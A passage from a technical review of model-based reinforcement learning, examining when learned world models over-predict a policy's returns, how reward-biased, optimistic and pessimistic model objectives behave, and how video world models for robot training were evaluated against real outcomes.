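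That result fits the theory better than the robot experiments do. In a deterministic task, an accurate model needs no correction, so removing the correction does little harm and may help exploration. When outcomes depend on chance, even a perfectly trained optimistic model needs the correction. MnM-approx has no such correction, and its robot tasks couldn't show how much that matters. Ghugare and colleagues added varying amounts of noise to HalfCheetah's dynamics, but they examined ALM's performance there, not its forecasts.

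*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) resolves the conflict between the penalty and exploration another way, by training the simulator against an adversarial policy that seeks out its largest errors. A critic learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, much like MnM's classifier, and directs data collection towards the regions that the simulator models badly. The agent's own policy is trained later, in the finished simulator. Because the simulator isn't rewarded for predicting high returns, its training doesn't encourage flattery.

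### How much the reward gradient adds

Later work suggests that these methods don't need the part of the objective that could cause flattery. Ni and colleagues rebuilt ALM without its reward model, its three-step predictions or any term that favours high values. Their encoder learns from two accuracy losses, one for Q values and one for the next representation. After 500,000 steps, this version did about as well as ALM on Ant and better on HalfCheetah and Walker. ALM did better only on Humanoid, the task with the most inputs. Ni and colleagues think this is because ALM's policy learns from gradients through the latent model, which are particularly useful in large tasks. They conclude that ALM's main advantage over model-free methods comes from its representations. Eysenbach worked on MnM, ALM and this study, so it isn't an independent replication, though it isn't a defence of the earlier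 claims either.

Transition Occupancy Matching, a 2023 method that Wei and colleagues review, splits the objective between the model and the policy in a similar way. It starts from an inequality much like MnM's, with a realism term and a log-reward term. The model trains only on the realism term and the policy only on the log reward. On simulated robots, the method learned faster than MBPO and reached higher returns.

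VMBPO, the third joint method, offers less evidence. Its exact weight for each recorded transition is exp(ηr + V(s′) − Q(s, a)), which is always 1 in a deterministic task with accurate values. If the value network overrates one next state by 1, that transition counts 2.7 times as much. But the loss can raise the probability only of recorded next states, so VMBPO is less likely than MnM-approx to predict that a puck slides when it doesn't. In their ablation, Chow and colleagues varied the amount of model-generated data and found that more of it generally sped up learning, except early on, when the model was still inaccurate. They didn't report a run without the value weighting.

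### Forecasts that nobody compared

Of these variants, only the full version of ALM has a direct comparison of forecasts and real returns. Ghugare and colleagues measured the difference on Ant and Walker throughout training, and Wei and colleagues summarise the result as consistent underestimation.

The forecast in that comparison includes the classifier penalty, but the penalty is too small to hide an inflated prediction. Even if the classifier gave each of three imagined steps only a 0.1% chance of being real, the penalty would total about 2, while a robot that earns 3 per step has a discounted return of 300. The forecast without the penalty was therefore probably too low as well, perhaps because the Q function lagged behind an improving policy. A forecast below the real return does not flatter the policy, although the reward gradient may still have raised it.

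Ghugare and colleagues report this comparison only for the complete method. It would be most informative for the version without the KL term, where the theory predicts the largest over-prediction. Running it without the value term would show whether that term, which hardly affects returns, raises forecasts at all.

Neither team varied the weight of the value term. They only included the term or left it out, and the range of weights Ghugare and colleagues tested applies to the classifier in the policy's reward. For a model with normally distributed predictions, if the encoder's output has standard deviation σ, value rises by k per unit of output and the value term has weight w, the best prediction shifts by wkσ² and the forecast rises by wk²σ². Doubling the weight should therefore double the flattery. If the forecast didn't change with w, its errors would have to come from another source.

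MnM-approx allows a test that needs even less compute, because its value term switches on in the middle of training. Just before that point, one could save the policy and duplicate the model, then continue training both copies of the model on the same recorded data, one with the value term and one without. Running the saved policy in both models and in the real task would give the three returns needed to measure flattery, and would require only one extra training run.

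## Models biased on purpose, towards high reward or against it

MnM and ALM put reward into the model's loss so that the model and the policy share an objective, and any optimism is a by-product. Other researchers add a reward term to bias the model on purpose, either towards optimism, so that the agent explores, or towards pessimism, so that it keeps to familiar behavior. This term has its own weight, which researchers can raise, lower or make negative without changing the rest of the loss. As before, the numbers in the examples below were made up for this report unless credited to a paper.

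### Why plain likelihood can settle on a poor policy

Suppose the sticking door still gives a reward of 10 when it opens, which happens half the time, but the robot's alternative is now a sure reward of 4. Pushing is better because it earns 5 on average. The robot pushes five times and the door opens once, which has a chance of about 16%. The maximum likelihood estimate of the probability of opening is then 0.2, so pushing looks worth 2 and the robot always takes the sure 4. Because it never pushes again, it gathers no new records that could correct the estimate.

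This is the pessimistic bias of self-collected data mentioned earlier. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) explains why the bias can't be optimistic in the long run. The fitted model becomes accurate for the actions the agent keeps taking, so it correctly predicts the return of the agent's policy. The agent chose that policy because it has the highest return in the model. The highest return in the model is therefore one that the policy really achieves, so it can't exceed the real optimum. In the example, the model's highest return is 4 and the real optimum is 5.

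Kumar and Becker proposed a remedy in 1982, which researchers call reward-biased maximum likelihood. It chooses the model q that maximises

α(t) · max_π J_q(π) + (1/t) Σ log q(s′ | s, a),

where the sum covers the t transitions recorded so far. The first term is a weight α(t) times the best return that any policy can achieve in the model, and the second is the average log-likelihood. The agent then follows the policy that is best in the chosen model. Any over-prediction that the first term causes is flattery, but in this case it is intentional.

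With a suitable weight, the flattery eventually disappears. The bias ensures that the model's best return ends up no lower than the real optimum. The likelihood still makes the model accurate for the actions that the agent keeps taking, so the agent actually gets that return, which means it can't be higher than the real optimum. The two are therefore equal, so the agent's policy is optimal and the model predicts its return correctly.

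### How quickly the bias has to fade

The weight has to shrink to zero, because a constant weight leaves a bias that more data can't remove. With the weight of 0.1 in the first door example, the model's estimate of the chance of opening stays at 0.71 however many pushes the robot records. The robot would therefore keep pushing forever, even if it could take a guaranteed reward of 6 instead.

But the weight must also shrink more slowly than 1/t. To see why, suppose we estimate a coin's probability of heads, p, by maximising p plus the total log-likelihood of t tosses. This gives p a weight of 1 relative to the total log-likelihood, which is the same as a weight of 1/t relative to the average.

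| Tosses | Heads | Chosen p | Bias | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no data to compare with | no data to compare with |
| 10 | 5 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5025 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

With no tosses, only the reward term affects p, so p goes to 1. Once there are tosses, having ten times as many cuts the bias to a tenth but the sampling error only to about a third. Because the bias shrinks faster than the sampling error, it can be too weak to make up for unlucky early tosses.

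The robot that saw one opening in five pushes will push again only once the weight on the return, relative to the total log-likelihood, reaches about 0.84. If α(t) is 0.5/t, that weight stays at 0.5 and the robot never goes back to the door. If α(t) is 0.1 ln(t)/t, the weight grows past 0.84 after about 4,300 steps. The chance of opening is then 0.60 under the chosen model, so the robot pushes and new records start to correct the estimate.

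Mete and colleagues (2020) used a weight of this logarithmic kind and proved that the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows only with the logarithm of time. In their simulations, the method beat two standard exploration algorithms. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2021) uses the same schedule for tasks with constraints. *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (2019), which covers repeated choices between slot machines, also uses a bias that has less influence as data accumulates.

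However, the proof of logarithmic regret needs a large weight. For a task with three states and two actions, where the rarest possible transition has probability 0.1 and the best policy beats the next best by 0.1 per step, the multiplier on the logarithm has to exceed 2,700. After a million tries of one action in one state, the proof would still allow the model's probabilities to differ from the recorded frequencies by about 0.2. The proof guarantees good behaviour in the long run, but not an accurate model in the meantime.

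The proof also assumes that the agent is given a list of impossible transitions in advance. Without that list, likelihood gives only limited protection against invented outcomes. Suppose an action led to the same next state in all n records, some impossible next state would be worth D more, and the training objective is the total log-likelihood plus w times the return. Moving a little probability to the impossible state raises the return term by w · D per unit of probability and lowers the log-likelihood by n. Training therefore gives the impossible state some probability whenever w · D is greater than n. The likelihood term prevents most such errors when n is 100 but very few when n is 1.

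As data grows, the reward-biased estimate of the probability that the gamble returns 10 approaches the true value of 0.5, while the probability in MnM's ideal model stays at 0.909.

### Optimism inside a large world model

In *Optimistic World Models* (February 2026), Mete and colleagues add the bias to DreamerV3 and to STORM, a world-model agent built on a transformer. The usual losses that fit the world model to data stay in place. The new loss uses imagined trajectories:

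−α Σ A · log q(s′ | s, a) − η Σ H(q).

A is the advantage, the imagined return minus the value network's estimate, divided by the typical range of returns. Minimising the first term makes an imagined next state more likely if it led to a better result than expected and less likely if the result was worse, as a policy gradient does with actions. The term therefore opens the path from reward to dynamics that the Dreamer agents block by design.

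H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how widely the prediction spreads probability over possible next states. The entropy term helps keep predictions from narrowing too soon. The optimism term trains the model only on next states that the model itself generates, so if it always generates the same one, there are no alternatives to compare it with. Adding the entropy term improved performance, but only at a small weight. The DreamerV3 version used η = 0.000003, and with η = 0.03 it learned nothing on a sparse-reward cartpole task.

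Mete and colleagues set the optimism weight α to 0.0001 in every task. They kept it constant, although the theory requires it to shrink, and they acknowledge that a constant is probably too simple. When α was 0.1, performance on the cartpole task collapsed.

In the coin example, the published weight of 0.0001 against the average log-likelihood is equivalent to a weight of 1 against the summed log-likelihood of 10,000 tosses, and it moves p only from 0.5 to 0.500025. The bias should therefore be negligible on transitions with plenty of data, and any real effect should come from imagined transitions unlike the recorded ones.

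Even a weight of 0.1 moves the estimate for a well-recorded coin only to 0.525, so the collapse needs another explanation. The model may have wrongly predicted good outcomes wherever it had little data, and the policy pursued them. Or the gradient, estimated from a limited number of imagined trajectories, may have been so noisy that it added errors to the model in every direction. Comparing predicted with real returns would distinguish the two, but Mete and colleagues don't report this comparison for this run or the successful ones.

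### Where the Atari gain comes from

On 26 Atari games, the optimistic version of DreamerV3 reached a mean score of 152.68%, against 97.45% for the original, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Two games account for almost all of the 55-point gain, which makes it weaker evidence for optimism than its size suggests. The table shows each game's share of the gain, calculated first from the mean of its ten runs and then from the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of runs.

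| Game | Contribution using means | Contribution using interquartile means |
|---|---|---|
| Krull | 30.6 | −5.5 |
| Up N Down | 23.0 | 19.1 |
| The other 24 games together | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Total | 55.2 | 15.3 |

In Krull, the mean score doubled from 8,320 to 16,816, while the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215. One or two exceptional runs must have produced the whole increase. The improvement in Up N Down is more convincing because the median also rose, from 14,185 to 51,325. The optimistic agent had a higher mean in 14 of the 26 games, a lower mean in 11, and tied in one. STORM gained less from optimism, going from 75.90% to 80.68%.

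Tasks with sparse rewards are a better test, since optimism should help most there. On a version of acrobot where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum and gets a reward only near the top, the mean score rose from 8.4 to 34.6. On sparse cartpole it rose from 664 to 747. In the Atari game Private Eye, STORM's mean rose from 116 to 2,120, but its median stayed at 100, so most runs still found almost no reward. These results fit the idea that mild optimism sometimes leads an agent to a reward it would otherwise miss, but they don't measure how optimistic the models became.

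### When new data make optimism safe

An optimistic agent acts on its forecasts, so it collects evidence that can refute them. A model that puts the door's chance of opening at 0.9 loses 0.51 units of log-likelihood per push on average, compared with an accurate model. If the robot pushes 100 times because of that forecast, the total loss is about 51 units, which a moderate reward term can no longer offset.

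Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, turn this idea into a general theorem. Their method, MEX, also maximises the model's best achievable return together with its fit to the data. To bound the regret, one can split the loss in each episode into two parts:

best real return − real return = (best real return − forecast) + (forecast − real return).

The chosen model scores at least as high on the joint objective as the true model would. Its forecast can therefore be below the best real return only if it fits the records better than the true model does. It can fit them only slightly better by chance, which limits the first bracket.

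The second bracket is the over-prediction, J_q(π) − J_p(π). To limit it, Liu and colleagues assume that the task has a low "generalized eluder coefficient". The coefficient is low if a model that fits the past data well can't keep being badly wrong about the next policy. Each large over-prediction then has to give the agent new information, so large over-predictions eventually stop.

Under these assumptions, the total regret over K episodes grows roughly with √K. With a hundred times as many episodes, the total regret is about ten times as large, so the average regret per episode falls to about a tenth. The theorem sets the weight in advance from the planned number of episodes. Relative to the average log-likelihood, the weight is proportional to 1/√K. It shrinks to zero, but more slowly than 1/K, as the older theory requires.

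The theorem assumes that the true dynamics are among the models the agent can choose from, which may not hold for a neural network of limited size. It also assumes that the agent finds the best model and policy exactly, whereas practical training takes small gradient steps. The theorem limits the total loss over many episodes, so an early forecast can still be far too high.

The practical model-based version of MEX is MBPO with a reward gradient added to the model's updates. Liu and colleagues gave this gradient a weight of 0.0001 or 0.001 and found that it raised returns on simulated robots, most clearly when the robot earned a reward only for reaching a target speed. That pattern may also explain why ALM gained so little from its value term, since ALM's benchmark tasks gave more frequent rewards. Comparing MEX with MBPO isolates the reward gradient better than comparing MnM-approx with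 MBPO, because MnM-approx also replaced the likelihood loss. But the experiment compared the agents' returns, not their forecasts, so it doesn't show how much the model flattered the policy.

### Optimism can favour the least accurate model

New data correct an optimistic model only if the agent's mistakes are informative. In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) found that neural networks can lead an optimistic agent to waste much of its experience. They trained several models, called an ensemble, to predict the next state. At each imagined step, the agent used the highest predicted reward and the predicted next state with the highest estimated value.

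The agent chose the least accurate models most often, as one would expect when it picks the highest of several noisy predictions. Suppose ten models make independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for nine of them and 3 for the tenth. The tenth model then gives the highest prediction about 31% of the time, compared with less than 8% for each of the others.

More models made the problem worse. On a simple pendulum task, the optimistic agent needed 2,000 steps with three models and 5,850 with ten. Pacchiano and colleagues then excluded any model whose forecast was too far from the ensemble's average. With the strictest limit, the agent needed 1,850 steps with three models and 3,300 with ten.

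This is model exploitation, not flattery, because the optimism came from choosing between the models' predictions. But a reward gradient also has its largest effect where the data barely constrain the model, because the model can change its predictions there without fitting the data much worse.

The same paper includes one of the few comparisons of an optimistic forecast with the true value. In a small tabular task, UCRL2, an algorithm that plans with the most favourable model the data allow, overestimated the value, and new data corrected the estimate only slowly. Pacchiano and colleagues think this explains the algorithm's poor performance.

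### Lowering the forecast when the data are fixed

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn from a fixed dataset, so its mistakes produce no new evidence. If the dataset contains no pushes of the door, a reward-biased model puts the chance of opening at 1, and it stays there. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, reverse the sign of the reward term. Their model minimises

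λ J_q(π) − average log q(s′, r | s, a),

so it learns to fit the records and to make the current policy's return low. The policy then trains to raise its return in this model, and the two updates alternate.

Reversing the sign in the coin example gives a mirror image. With no tosses, p goes to 0. With 5 heads in 10 tosses it is 0.475, and with 50 in 100 it is 0.4975. The robot therefore avoids an untried door, but the model still gives a nearly correct probability for a door with a long record.

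The theory behind RAMBO, by Uehara and Sun, uses the set of models that are close to the maximum-likelihood model on the recorded states and actions. With high probability, this set contains the true dynamics. If it does, the lowest return that any model in the set predicts for a policy is a lower bound on the policy's real return. The bound is in plain rewards, without a logarithm or a classifier. A policy that maximises it should do nearly as well as any policy whose behaviour the dataset covers.

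The algorithm only approximates this. Rigter and colleagues replace the strict limit on distance from the data with a fixed weight λ and take gradient steps instead of finding the worst model. If training hasn't found that model, the forecast can still be above the real return. This happened in a small test where the agent takes a single action and the dataset covers only a few narrow ranges of actions. The Q values for unrecorded actions were too high after five rounds, but after 50 rounds RAMBO had lowered them and the policy chose the best recorded action.

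In another example, the likelihood term determined the RAMBO model's predictions where there was data, and the reward term determined them elsewhere. The dataset contained actions between −0.3 and 0.3, but the agent could choose anything from −1 to 1. Within the recorded range, higher actions led to better states. A model trained by likelihood alone extended this trend, so the agent chose an action near 1, for which the forecast was far too high. The RAMBO model still fitted the recorded actions but predicted bad states outside their range, so the agent chose about 0.3.

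### What RAMBO's ablation removed

Rigter and colleagues removed the term that trains the model to lower the policy's return and kept the likelihood term. Over 12 datasets from simulated robots, where an expert scores 100 on each, the total score fell from 826 to 694. Over six maze datasets, it fell from 67 to 46. Pessimism therefore helped overall, but the benefit varied widely. With five-step rollouts on medium-quality data, the one-legged Hopper scored 92.8 with the term and 47.5 without it, while HalfCheetah scored 77.6 with it and 75.5 without. For eight of the 18 datasets, the best settings gave the term a weight of zero.

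The term could also do harm. On one Walker dataset, the robot scored 85.0 without it and 62.1 with it at the same rollout length. In the runs with the term, a measure that combines the average Q value with its variance over time rose from 259 to more than 4 million. Training a model to lower the return therefore doesn't ensure stable or cautious value estimates.

Rigter and colleagues never removed the likelihood term, so the ablation doesn't directly test its effect. They argue that without it, training could change the model arbitrarily as long as the policy's return fell. Their closest evidence is that when λ was too high, training could become unstable and the Q values extremely negative. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from a model free to flatter the policy.

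### The same gradient with opposite signs

MEX takes its reward gradient from RAMBO and reverses the sign. In both methods, the model predicts rewards as well as next states, so the gradient can change the predicted reward directly. Both methods and the optimistic world models rescale the advantages before using them, which makes the weights roughly comparable.

| Method | Effect of the reward term on the forecast | Weight | New data during training | Reported effect of a much larger weight |
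|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic DreamerV3 | raises it | 0.0001 | yes | performance collapses at 0.1 |
| MEX, model-based version | raises it | 0.0001 or 0.001 | yes | none reported |
| RAMBO | lowers it | 0.0003 or 0 | no | training can become unstable |

All three keep the reward term very small next to the likelihood term. This suggests that the data-consistency term is needed whether the reward term raises the forecast or lowers it, since either can ruin a model if unopposed. The evidence is indirect because a large weight on the reward term also amplifies gradient noise, which is another reason to keep it small. Only ALM directly ablates the data-consistency term, and it doesn't compare forecasts with real returns.

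A likelihood term constrains the model only on recorded transitions. For a coin tossed n times, adding a reward term with weight w to the total log-likelihood shifts the estimated probability p by about w · p(1 − p)/n, up or down depending on the sign of w. When n is zero, the formula puts no limit on the shift. An agent that keeps collecting data can correct the model by trying the actions it is optimistic about, which increases n for those actions. With fixed data, n stays at zero for untried actions, however long or carefully the model is fitted.

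Because the gradient is the same, the two-copy test for flattery described earlier could use three copies, trained on a fixed dataset with positive, zero and negative weights. If the data-consistency term works as the coin example suggests, the three forecasts should nearly agree for a policy that stays close to the data and differ more for one that doesn't. A fourth copy, trained with the positive weight but without the likelihood term, should give forecasts that are too high for both policies.

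## Over-optimistic models that never saw the policy's objective

Models fitted only to data can also over-predict returns. To judge how much the reward gradient adds, we need to know how large this over-prediction can get. None of the models in the experiments below was trained to make returns high.

### The agent that put out imagined fireballs

The best-known case is the agent that Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained in *World Models* for a Doom scenario where monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Two networks learned from 10,000 recorded games of random play. One learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and the other learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. A controller with only 1,088 weights then learned to play entirely inside these predictions. An evolutionary search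 chose the controller's weights, so no gradient of the score passed through the model.

In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could also read the prediction network's internal state, which made the model's weaknesses easier to find. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the phrase "model exploitation" caught on after this work and the paper that introduced MBPO.

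Ha and Schmidhuber then varied how randomly they sampled from the model's predictions. This setting is called temperature, but it is unrelated to the temperature in VMBPO. They trained a controller at each setting and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game | Over-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
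| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random play scores 210, so at the lowest temperature the model predicted an almost perfect score for a controller that was no better than random. Exploitation explains little of the gap between the predicted and actual scores. The model had so little randomness at that temperature that its monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller would therefore have scored close to 2,100 in the model. At a temperature of 1 the monsters did fire, and exploitation is a more likely cause of the remaining gap.

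Changing only the sampling therefore turned an extremely optimistic model into a slightly pessimistic one. Comparing a joint method with an ordinary one requires sampling from both models in the same way.

### A small error can reverse a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks when a model's errors can mislead an agent at all. Its definition concerns the order of policies, whatever the size of the over-prediction. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

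J_p(π) > J_p(π′) and J_q(π′) > J_q(π).

A model is exploitable in this sense if π has a higher true return than π′ but the model predicts a higher return for π′. A model that adds 50 to every policy's return over-predicts badly but isn't exploitable, because the policies stay in the same order. A model that underestimates every policy can still be exploitable if its errors reverse the order of two policies.

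A two-state example from one of the paper's proofs shows how small the errors can be. The agent earns 1 per step in the good state and nothing in the bad state, which it can never leave. Action A always keeps the agent in the good state, while action B moves it to the bad state with probability δ. The model swaps the effects of the two actions.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99. Every probability in the model is then within 0.01 of the truth. The true return is 100 for always choosing A and 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, for always choosing B. The model predicts about 50 for A and 100 for B, so an agent that relies on it chooses B and loses about half its return.

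Ordinary data can lead to a similar mistake. A record of 100 tries of B contains no falls 37% of the time, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of B's fall probability is then zero. If B gives slightly more reward per step than A, the agent will prefer B.

The paper's main theorem is that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, even within a small range. Every model is then exploitable unless the available policies rank in exactly the same order in the model as in reality, or all have the same return in the model or in reality.

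At each policy, the proof compares the direction of change in action probabilities that raises the real return fastest with the direction that raises the predicted return fastest. If these directions differ at any policy, some small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other. The policies before and after that change are the pair that the definition requires. If the directions agree everywhere, the real and predicted returns must rank all policies identically. The theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and it still holds when the agent considers only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. It doesn't apply when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, which an imperfect model may rank correctly.

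A reversal between two almost equal policies does little harm, so the paper also limits how large a reversal can be. Let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the model's probability for any event after any action is wrong by at most δ, then reality and the model can't disagree about two policies by more than

h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

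in both directions at once. With δ = 0.01, this rules out reversals larger than 1 only if h is at most 11. With h = 100, the model's probabilities would have to be correct to within about 0.0001. The two-state example reaches the limit exactly, so no better general guarantee exists.

Most models probably do much better than the worst case. The paper compares pairs of three-state worlds at γ = 0.9, with a single family of policies. One pair had a δ of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, while another had a smaller δ of 0.64 but a largest reversal of 4.35. How badly a model misleads an agent therefore depends on where its errors fall as well as on their size.

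The theorems apply to any imperfect model, however it was trained, so stopping the reward gradient doesn't keep a model from ranking policies wrongly.

### Video models that have seen too few failures

In 2026, several teams trained robot policies inside video world models and compared the results with real attempts. The policies were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The world model generates the next video frames from recent frames and the robot's planned actions, and a separate network classifies the generated video as a success or a failure. The world model is trained only to reproduce recorded video, so it receives no gradient from the reward.

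Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, blame the over-optimism of such models on training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. They worked with a real robot arm on five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, scooping snacks and erasing marks from a whiteboard. To test the world model, they took 50 short clips of the robot handling an object, 30 of successes and 20 of failures. They replayed the recorded actions in the model and checked whether the predicted outcome matched the real one.

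| Data used to fine-tune the world model | Real successes imagined as successes | Real failures imagined as successes | Imagined success rate (real rate: 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 | 78% |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 | 54% |

Adding the policy's attempts, many of them failures, turned an over-prediction of 18 percentage points into an under-prediction of 6. The actions came from recordings, so no policy could search the model for errors during this test. One-sided data therefore look like the main cause. However, the second model also had more data, and no run added the same number of successes instead. But more data of any kind should reduce both false and missed successes, and missed successes rose from 2 to 4.

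In VLAW, too, the policy and the world model share data but not an objective. In each round, the robot makes 50 real attempts at each kind of task. The world model trains on all of them with an ordinary video-prediction loss. The policy trains only on successes, both real ones and those the judging network picks from 500 imagined attempts per task. Success rates rose by 39.2 percentage points overall, and the imagined attempts accounted for 11.6 of those points.

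This filter applies only to the policy's data. If the world model also trained only on successes, it would become over-optimistic again.

### A frozen model can become more over-optimistic

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained their world model on the policy's own attempts from the start. Most of their tests used LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark that stands in for the real world here. For each suite of ten tasks, they trained the world model on 1,500 attempts, froze it and then improved the policy inside it. Their training curves show that success inside the world model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind.

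A frozen model can't learn to flatter the policy, so the growing gap must come from changes in the policy. As the policy changes, it takes actions that are rarer in the model's training data, and training rewards it for any model error that looks like success. So a gap that widens during training is weak evidence of flattery, even in a joint method.

Jiang and colleagues use two remedies. They collect 1,000 attempts with the improved policy and train the world model further on them. They also start some imagined rollouts from recorded frames just before the point where the policy usually fails. Errors in generated video build up from frame to frame, so by the time the gripper reaches an object, the model may show a successful grasp where the real gripper would fail. Starting later in the task leaves less time for errors to build up.

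The table gives average success rates on two of the LIBERO suites, where the starting policy scored 50.0%.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| World model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| World model trained on 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 original and 1,000 newer attempts, but no starts near decisive moments | 79.7% |
| Full method | 82.5% |

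An extra 1,000 attempts added 1.7 points when they came from the original policy and 6.7 points when they came from the improved one. The policies' average success also rose on real robots, with 30 trials per task, from 51.1% to 80.0% on three tasks with one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on three tasks with a less precise arm.

### What a correlation of 0.97 leaves open

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to robots with several cameras and compared its forecasts with reality more directly. For each of three tasks, the researchers ran two policies 120 times each in the world model and 120 times each on a real robot, with matching starting images. Across the six task-policy pairs, imagined and real success rates had a correlation of 0.97.

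This is encouraging, but a correlation is unaffected by constant errors. If every imagined success rate were 20 points too high, the correlation would still be perfect. Pooling the tasks also raises the correlation, because a model can score well just by identifying which tasks are hard. Improving a policy requires the model to compare policies on the same task, and this test contains only three such comparisons.

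Zhou and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.94. With six items and no ties, that means exactly one pair of neighbours in the ranking swapped places. If those neighbours were two policies for the same task, the model ranked the worse one higher. The swap could also be due to chance, since a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points after 120 trials.

The model did overestimate completion rates in a longer task, in which the robot packs a phone into a box in four stages lasting about 700 control steps. When it generated the whole task from the first frame, its overestimates grew in the later stages. Its estimates stayed closer to the real rates when it started each stage from recorded frames.

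This also gave the team a better way to train. The starting policy packed the phone in 6 of 20 trials, and the best policy trained on full-length rollouts packed it in 11. A policy that practised each stage equally often from recorded starting points succeeded in 15. But when training started from each stage only as often as full-length rollouts reached it, the policy succeeded in 4. More accurate rollouts were therefore not enough, because the policy also needed plenty of practice on the last stage.

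### Paying less for doubtful successes

Another approach is to accept that the generated video will contain errors and reduce the reward for successes that depend on them. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score each eight-frame piece of generated video from 0 (faithful) to 1 (unreliable). They derived the training targets by comparing generated video with real video of the same actions, but the trained network doesn't need real video of what happens next.

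They tested the network on 50 video clips, 18 of which people had labelled unreliable. Given one unreliable and one faithful clip, the network scored the unreliable one higher 94% of the time. A score based only on image quality did so 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A sharp, convincing picture is therefore a poor sign that the events in it could really happen.

The policy then receives the reward (1 − αH)R, where R is the original reward, H is the unreliability score and α sets the strength of the discount. This resembles a realism penalty, but it removes at most a fraction α of the reward. The discount makes the policy prefer real successes to invented ones, but with α = 0.3, a completely invented success still receives 0.7, while a realistic failure receives nothing.

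Average success on three LIBERO suites reached 63.7%, which is 15.0 points above the starting policy. The same method without the discount reached 60.9%, so most of the gain came from practising in the world model. The discount raised success by 8.0 points on one suite and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on the third. There, Chen and colleagues got a better result with α = 1, at which a completely invented success earns nothing. They also ran two tasks on a real robot, with 20 trials each. The policy succeeded in 32 of the 40 trials, only three more than WoVR and five more than the starting policy.

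### A search that did not mainly find errors

Optimising actions inside a learned model doesn't always lead to serious exploitation of the model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) follows the gradient of predicted return back through the model to improve the planned actions, which should be an efficient way to find errors that overstate reward. Adding this search to BMPC, an existing agent with a trained model and policy, raised the mean score over 24 simulated control tasks by 20.5%. These scores were measured in the tasks themselves, not predicted by the learned model, so the search can't have found mainly errors.

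The search is very limited, which probably explains the result. At each moment the planner takes five action sequences from the policy, looks three steps ahead and makes one gradient adjustment. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the new real state. Errors have little time to build up, and the actions stay close to those the policy was already likely to produce.

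Spieler and Behnke also penalise plans on which several value networks disagree. The penalty can't explain much of BMPC's improvement, because removing it barely changed the score on three of four tasks. On the fourth, where a robot presses a button, removing it raised the success rate from 0.67 to 1. The penalty mattered more when they used the planner while training TD-MPC2, a related agent. They report that BMPC has smaller value errors than TD-MPC2, which other researchers found to overestimate values.

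Looking further ahead or making more gradient adjustments sometimes lowered the score, and Spieler and Behnke suspect that an inaccurate model was the cause. This fits the safe-horizon theorem, in which the same model error can cause larger reversals when more future steps matter.

### How to recognise flattery among other errors

Suppose a joint method forecasts a 78% success rate for a policy that actually succeeds 60% of the time. That would not prove flattery, because the first VLAW model made the same error without any reward gradient. The two-copy test described earlier would show how much of the 18-point error comes from flattery. If the copy without the gradient forecasts 75%, flattery accounts for 3 points. If it forecasts 54%, as the second VLAW model did, flattery accounts for all 18, and the gradient has also offset 6 points of pessimism.

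More data can help tell the causes apart. In the robot experiments, real failures and fresh attempts by the current policy made the world models' forecasts more realistic. Such data would not remove flattery from a joint objective that gives the reward term a fixed weight against the average log-likelihood, as in the first door example. A gap that remains after plenty of recent data from the same policy is therefore better evidence of flattery than a large gap early in training. It isn't proof, because a network too small to represent the world can also stay wrong however much data it gets, as the blurred maze model did with its walls.
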